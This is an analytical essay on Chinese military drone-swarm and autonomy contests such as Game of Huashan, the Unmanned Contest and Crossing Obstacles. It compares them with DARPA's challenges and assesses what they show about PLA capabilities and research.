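The organisers of "Game of Huashan-2023" argued that traditional countermeasures cost too much for what they achieve against massed, cheap and highly mobile drones, so they set one swarm against another. According to CSET, the live competition consisted of precision strikes, interception along a route, cooperative encirclement, and a face-to-face duel held as a demonstration event. The organisers assessed coordinated attacks on fixed and moving targets, adaptation to an opponent's moves, and the defence of an important site.

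Interception and encirclement are hard because the target moves. A drone that chases another of the same speed from directly behind will never catch it. It has to predict where the target is going and cut it off, or work with other drones to block its escape. But if the defenders all go after the same intruder, they leave gaps for other intruders. The contest's algorithms therefore had to use game-theoretic strategies, in which each side's best move depends on what the other is likely to do.

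The rules allowed the algorithms to use only real-time data on the targets' positions. This suggests the organisers supplied the positions, or at least treated finding the targets as a separate problem. If so, "Game of Huashan" mainly tested decisions and coordination. The first Unmanned Contest had required the drones to do their own sensing, so a good result in one contest wouldn't guarantee one in the other.

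The second contest, "Yuanrong Qihang-2023A", covered confrontation between swarms and what its organisers called information countermeasures against small drones. CSET doesn't list the contest's individual tasks. The organisers complained about the autonomy, capacity and speed of existing counter-swarm systems. Those complaints are about defence against swarms, so they are little evidence of how good the PLA's own attacking swarms were.

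*非完全信息下无人机集群对抗研究综述*, a 2024 review by Xue Jian, Zhao Lin and colleagues, divides combat between swarms into assessing the situation, inferring the enemy's intentions, planning tasks and choosing manoeuvres. Each stage depends on the one before, and the situation keeps changing while the software works through them. A system that needs a person to approve each step may therefore respond too slowly, and more targets mean more work at every stage. Xue and colleagues still counted incomplete information and the control of large, mixed swarms among the field's unsolved challenges.

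CSET also lists a "Counter Uncrewed Supremacy" competition, which collected ideas, technologies and algorithms for counter-drone equipment. Judging by its name, it may be related to the Unmanned Contest, but CSET doesn't describe any connection.

### Did winning technology reach the Air Force?

Before the first contest, Ma reported that winning technology would get priority consideration for use in Air Force projects. Global Times's website published the same text under the more cautious headline that the military "may" adopt the technology. Clay later described the reward more narrowly, as priority in the Air Force's preliminary equipment research, which is early work on technologies that may or may not lead to a weapon. Even if the Air Force kept its promise, a winning team could have received research money without its software ever flying on an Air Force drone.

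Clay also found a possible link between the contest and a real system. In October 2020, the contest's WeChat account posted an article announcing that CETC had created China's first operational drone swarm. A video showed a flight test by CETC's Academy of Electronic Science, in which fixed-wing drones worked with ground systems to carry out reconnaissance and precision strikes. Clay suggested that at least part of the system resembled what the contest had achieved, but said a firmer judgement would need more official information.

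The post is weak evidence that the contest contributed to the 2020 system. The academy that tested the swarm also co-managed the contest, so the contest's account had reason to publicise the test whether or not any entrant had contributed. Between contests, the account mostly posted articles about the US military's use of AI. CETC also had its own swarm programme before any team competed, and the 2020 system could have come entirely from it. CETC flew 200 drones, beating an earlier record of 119, and Duan and colleagues report that it released two small folding-wing drones from the air at low altitude.

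A contract with a winning team would be much better evidence, as would a patent or paper describing contest software and its later use in a military drone. Clay, Duan and colleagues, and Liu mention none of these. Liu's page does describe work that could transfer, such as joint decision-making software that a team has tried on real aircraft, but it mentions no military customer.

The systems that China showed in 2026 are no easier to trace to the contest. In March, state television broadcast a full demonstration of the Atlas swarm system, which consists of the Swarm-2 launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) describes the system but doesn't mention the contest or its entrants. Atlas and the contest drones need some of the same abilities, but any swarm that searches for targets and attacks them needs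 those abilities too.

Liang reports that a CETC institute assessed Chinese swarms in September 2026. The institute said that China had fully mastered formation changes, route planning and task allocation in large fixed-wing swarms, which are close to what the first contest demanded. It was more modest about getting different kinds of craft to work together and adapting tactics against an opponent, which are closer to the demands of the third contest and the 2023 counter-swarm events. CETC develops swarms and so has an interest in describing them favourably, which makes its admissions more informative than its claims of success. The institute also complained of duplicated projects and too much attention to hype, and warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat.

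Another contest suggests that getting algorithms into equipment remained a problem. The Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, which had supported the Unmanned Contest, also co-hosts the "Zhihang Cup" for drone algorithms. At the launch of the fourth cup's live round in August 2026, the organisers said they wanted to close the "last kilometre" between code and its use in equipment, China Youth Daily reported. They had chosen the finalists from 66 teams, representing 55 universities, that entered an online simulation round. The finalists had to get a swarm to identify targets together and combine the drones' observations into one picture. The cup had run since 2022, but this was the first time it had moved from simulation to real aircraft.

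## Are the contests a Chinese counterpart to DARPA's challenges?

As in DARPA's challenges, the organisers of the Chinese contests set a task, teams compete at it and the best performance wins. The Chinese contests differ from DARPA's in who sponsors them, what the winners get and, above all, how much the organisers publish. Outsiders could tell from DARPA's results how fast the machines were improving, but they can't tell this from the published results of Crossing Obstacles and the Unmanned Contest.

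The 2016 Popular Science article *An Autonomous Robot Contest* calls Crossing Obstacles "akin to the U.S. military's DARPA Grand Challenges", but only in passing, and it doesn't compare their rules or results. Clay's account in The Diplomat and Chloe Moffett's CSET survey don't mention DARPA. Clay's earlier Diplomat article, *The PLA's New Push for Military Technology Innovation* (2020), compares DARPA with the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, not with any contest. According to Clay, the commission lacks DARPA's name recognition and its "vision and research prowess".

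### How DARPA's challenges worked

In the 2004 race, DARPA looked beyond its usual defence contractors to the public for the first time in its 45 years, according to *DARPA Grand Challenge*. The agency offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive the 142-mile desert course in under ten hours. It received more than 100 applications and chose 25 finalists. Fifteen of them started the race, and none finished. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. A Stanford team won the only prize, $2 million, and two Carnegie Mellon robots finished close behind, according to Scientific American's *A New Robot Rolls, and a New Prize Is Set*.

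The third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, put the vehicles in traffic. Carnegie Mellon won $2 million, and its vehicle was the first autonomous one to deal with both crewed and uncrewed traffic in an urban setting, according to *DARPA Prize Competitions*. While planning this race, DARPA was also paying the builders of Crusher, the off-road research vehicle, to take what Scientific American called a steady and predictable path to autonomy, and it used the races for less conventional ideas.

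The Service Academies Swarm Challenge of April 2017 was open only to the US military, naval and air force academies, which sent more than 40 students. DARPA supplied all the hardware and much of the software, according to its *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Live-Fly Competition Begins* (2017). Each academy received 20 fixed-wing and 20 four-rotor drones, and could field up to 25 at once in each of two 30-minute rounds. The teams played capture the flag in a cube of airspace 500 metres on a side. They scored by hitting opposing drones with simulated weapons, landing on the other team's flag, and launching many drones quickly and keeping them in the air.

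DARPA published the score of every match in *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017). Navy beat Air Force 86–81 in the final, with 19 simulated hits in the air and six landings on the flag to Air Force's 18 and four. DARPA also explained some of the results. Air Force, for example, beat Army 58–30 largely because it could get a bigger swarm into the air quickly. DARPA reported that with 60 aircraft flying in the final, the network reached its limits and both teams found it harder to send commands.

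DARPA allowed these commands because it wanted one person to be able to supervise many drones. The first Unmanned Contest banned human intervention in flight, so its rules required more autonomy. But the American students had to beat an opponent who reacted to their tactics, and it is unclear whether competitors in the first Unmanned Contest did.

### Where the Chinese contests differ

The Chinese Army's Equipment Department, which runs Crossing Obstacles, equips troops, while DARPA is a research agency and doesn't. An outside firm that enters a Chinese contest may therefore have closer contact with a customer than a DARPA entrant does. In the Unmanned Contest, however, it also has to show its work to a possible competitor, because the Air Force's research academy shares the management with CETC, which develops its own swarms.

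The Chinese body most like DARPA is probably the Science and Technology Commission, which hosted a counter-drone contest in 2018. In 2020 it also sought ideas from the public, and accepted 755 of them before its first open day that September. At the open day, 44 people from universities, institutes and companies talked with the commission's leaders. Clay compares the event to the US Air Force's "Pitch Day", except that no contracts were signed on the spot. Around the time of the commission's call for proposals in April 2020, the Equipment Development Department added a "Rapid Support" section to its procurement website, where outsiders could submit research projects, including ones to adapt civilian technology for military use.

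DARPA has also admitted foreign teams. Eleven teams from eight countries competed in the first scored round of its underground robotics challenge, according to DARPA's *Rolling, Walking, Flying, and Floating, SubT Challenge Teams Traverse the Tunnel Circuit* (2019). Neither Clay nor Moffett mentions foreign entrants in a PLA contest. Within China, many contests are open to almost any kind of organisation. Moffett reports that the Air Force's first "Tianxing Cup", for air combat algorithms, drew 306 teams from military and civilian institutes, universities, state firms and private companies. DARPA's swarm challenge was much more restricted, more like Fengying 2026, which was only for PLA units.

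The rewards differ too. DARPA's vehicle races offered large cash prizes, which the winner received whether or not the military wanted the machine. The 2017 swarm winners got only a trophy and bragging rights, though all three academies kept the equipment. Clay and Moffett mention no cash prizes in the PLA contests. The reported rewards are mostly promises of priority in research or purchasing, which are worth something only if the military later spends money.

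American winners don't automatically get contracts either. The team behind Mayhem, the program that won DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge for finding and fixing software flaws, did later receive an $8 million contract from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, according to a separate CSET article on prize competitions. In a longer study of federal prizes, CSET still advised sponsors to work directly with bodies like that unit to make it easier to buy what the contests produced. Neither Clay nor Moffett names a similar contract for the winner of a PLA contest.

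The PLA publishes some contest rules but often leaves out details. One notice in Moffett's survey identifies the host only as "a certain Army unit", and another gives the contest's name as "XXXX-2024". According to Clay, one of the five subject areas in the Rocket Force's 2020 contest was by invitation only. It covered detecting and recognising objects in images under complex conditions.

The gap in results is much bigger. DARPA's desert races went from no finishers to five in 19 months, on courses of similar length, so anyone could see the improvement. Crossing Obstacles has run for longer, but its tasks have changed and no completion rates are public. DARPA's openness also exposes it to criticism. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) called one of the agency's biggest contests a failure within a month of the final. The organisers of Crossing Obstacles have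 not released enough information to show whether it has succeeded or failed.

### Have the contests changed military research?

Clay argues that the "changing mindset" behind the contests matters more than the technology on show. On this view, a contest can be worthwhile even if the military never buys a winning machine, because it brings new people into military research and gets the PLA used to working with them.

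DARPA's races are a good precedent for part of this argument. In 2004 the agency wanted to help make a third of US ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and the military missed that target. But the races brought together people who went on to develop self-driving cars. Brian Pierce, a DARPA office director, told Defense Media Network that many of the leaders in that field had competed in the races. However, these people mostly built a civilian industry. For the PLA to benefit in the way Clay expects, its contestants would have to stay in military work, or at least let the military use what they develop. Clay suggests looking at where the winners of the Rocket Force contest later work, which would be a good test, but has no data on this.

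It is also unclear how many entrants are really new. Of the five entrants Moffett names from the Navy's 2023 contest, two belong to the PLA, one is the state shipbuilder, and a fourth, Northwestern Polytechnical University, has long specialised in defence research. Only Peking University looks like an outsider. Swarm research has a similar pattern. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a study for the American research organisation CNA, cites a 2022 Chinese journal article that listed PLA academies and universities, along with institutes from the aviation and shipbuilding industries, as the main organisations in the field.

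*China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* reports that, by the defence ministry's count, private firms were the largest group of lead organisations in Crossing Obstacles 2018. This is the best evidence that the contests attract newcomers. Famous institutions are also the most likely to appear in a short list of entrants, so such lists may omit smaller newcomers. But a private firm isn't necessarily new to defence, and the ministry didn't say how many of these firms had worked for the PLA before.

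Clay conceded in October 2020 that it might be too early to judge what the PLA's new measures had produced. Some might even see the push to bring in civilians as a sign that military-civil fusion was going less smoothly than the Party wanted. Clay replied that intentions matter in a competition between states. They do, but they show only what the PLA was trying to do. The continuation of the contests is stronger evidence, as several services and other PLA bodies were still announcing new ones in 2023 and 2024.

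### What do the chosen tasks reveal?

In a survey that CSET had published by the end of April 2026, Moffett uses the contests to work out what the PLA wants and what it finds difficult. Moffett searched a dataset of PLA notices from 2023 and 2024 for words such as "challenge", "competition" and "wargame". The word "challenge" alone brought up about 90 related documents, from which Moffett selected 14 main contests. A second list, based on Chinese media reports, contains 18 nationwide contests, mostly from the last few years. At least three contests or series, including Crossing Obstacles, are on both lists, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

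Moffett's first finding is that the PLA is trying to get its forces to work together across domains, such as air, sea and cyberspace. Ten of the 14 contests span at least two domains, but only four of them combine two or more physical domains. The other six qualify only because Moffett counts cyberspace and information as domains. One of these is the Tianxing Cup, where programs fight one-on-one air battles. The PLA may well be serious about joint operations, but the contests are weaker evidence of this than the figure of ten makes them appear.

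The second finding is that the PLA is very interested in unmanned systems, particularly drones, and in ways to stop them. Five of the 14 contests explicitly concern attack-and-defence uses of drones or AI. Of the 18 contests in the media list, Moffett labels eight as unmanned systems of any kind, and only four of those specifically as aerial drones or counter-drone work. These labels contradict Moffett's statement that more than half of the 18 focused on drones and counter-drone measures. Unmanned systems are still the largest group, ahead of AI with five and cybersecurity with four, so the finding holds in a weaker form.

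Thirdly, Moffett finds that the PLA is widening its network of partners in universities, the military and industry. The survey shows that many kinds of organisation take part, but it provides little evidence about growth because it has no comparable count of contests or entrants from earlier years. Moffett suggests that future research could cover a longer period.

The survey has other limits, most of which Moffett acknowledges. It uses only public sources, and its documents are a small fraction of the PLA's procurement notices from those years. One of the 14 entries is a tender to build a platform for AI contests, not a contest. The English summaries come from Google Translate, which is adequate for identifying a contest's subject but less so for fine distinctions, such as which body hosted an event and which carried it out.

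A more basic problem is that the PLA chooses what to publish. It may announce contests that make it look innovative and keep its most sensitive work secret. But entrants also use the notices as instructions, so a host that misdescribes its problem will get useless entries. The 2023 counter-swarm notice also admits weaknesses, which is hard to explain as publicity. The tasks are therefore better evidence of the PLA's priorities than the reports of winners, though they can't reveal priorities that the PLA keeps out of public contests.

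### Can a contest show what the PLA can do?

In 2019 Elsa Kania treated the contests as one of many signs that individual services were working on autonomy. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) warned that a system's level of autonomy "cannot be readily assessed by appearance alone". A vehicle that drives itself and one with a hidden operator can look the same on video. Kania also said that misdirection or disinformation was possible, but thought PLA capabilities very likely went well beyond what public sources show. A contest could therefore make the PLA look either stronger or weaker than it is.

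DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, was less cautious. It wrote that the tasks in a student contest in Shanghai, which included stopping several hostile drones at once and combining air and ground systems, mirrored real PLA operations, and it took the event as a sign of an accelerating arms race. But an entry built for a military task isn't necessarily a military capability, especially if it is a lightly modified commercial product, as many were at the first final of China's national student contest.

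Contests, including DARPA's, are also easier than combat. In 2017 DARPA provided restricted airspace and simulated weapons, and handled problems such as batteries, transport and upkeep so that the students could concentrate on tactics. Such simplification helps in comparing teams, but success shows only that a method can work under the contest's rules. Further tests are needed to establish whether it works against an enemy who doesn't follow those rules.

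Even detailed scores might not show how good a swarm is. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) reviewed ways of testing unmanned swarms and found unclear measures, vague standards and outdated methods. Testing is difficult partly because a swarm's behaviour emerges from the interactions between its members, so testing each drone separately isn't enough.

Chinese officers have also been cautious about swarms. In May 2021, CETC tested a launcher for up to 200 fixed-wing drones. Ditter quotes an Air Force professor, Senior Colonel Wang Mingliang, who called the test a very important step towards a "true swarm". By then the Unmanned Contest had taken place at least twice, and seven months earlier its social media account had announced that China had an operational swarm. Wang's remark suggests the announcement overstated China's progress.

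China has advanced since then. Ditter writes that rapid development began in 2021, when a new five-year plan gave military drones more support. He reports that Chinese authors believe their country is catching up with the United States in swarms or has overtaken it. The contests may have helped, but so would the extra money and the work of dozens of research institutes, and Ditter doesn't separate their effects.

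Much of China's strength in drones also has little to do with contests. *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion* (Singer and Van Oudenaren, 2025) says that China's civilian drone industry would allow it to deploy drones on an unprecedented scale in a war over Taiwan. Ditter cautions that production figures don't show what the PLA can do with the drones, because the same machine can be programmed for many tasks. The Unmanned Contest is mainly relevant to that programming. It gives little idea of how many drones factories could supply or how quickly they could replace losses.

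Civilian research can cover some of what the contests leave out. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), Seth Hosford's analysis for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, examines work on batteries, data links and protection against false navigation signals. Better batteries could let a drone fly farther or carry more, which would matter in a war even if no contest tested them. But Hosford describes possible routes into military use, and neither a promising laboratory battery nor a contest winner is a fielded weapon.

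Purchases would be more direct evidence. The organisers of the 2025 contest on cooperation between different kinds of craft said that a project group would develop the best technologies further during the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). If that happens, some of the work may appear in later procurement notices. CSET, in its study of the PLA's requests for military AI, recommends sustained monitoring of public sources for early signs that the PLA is putting such systems into service.
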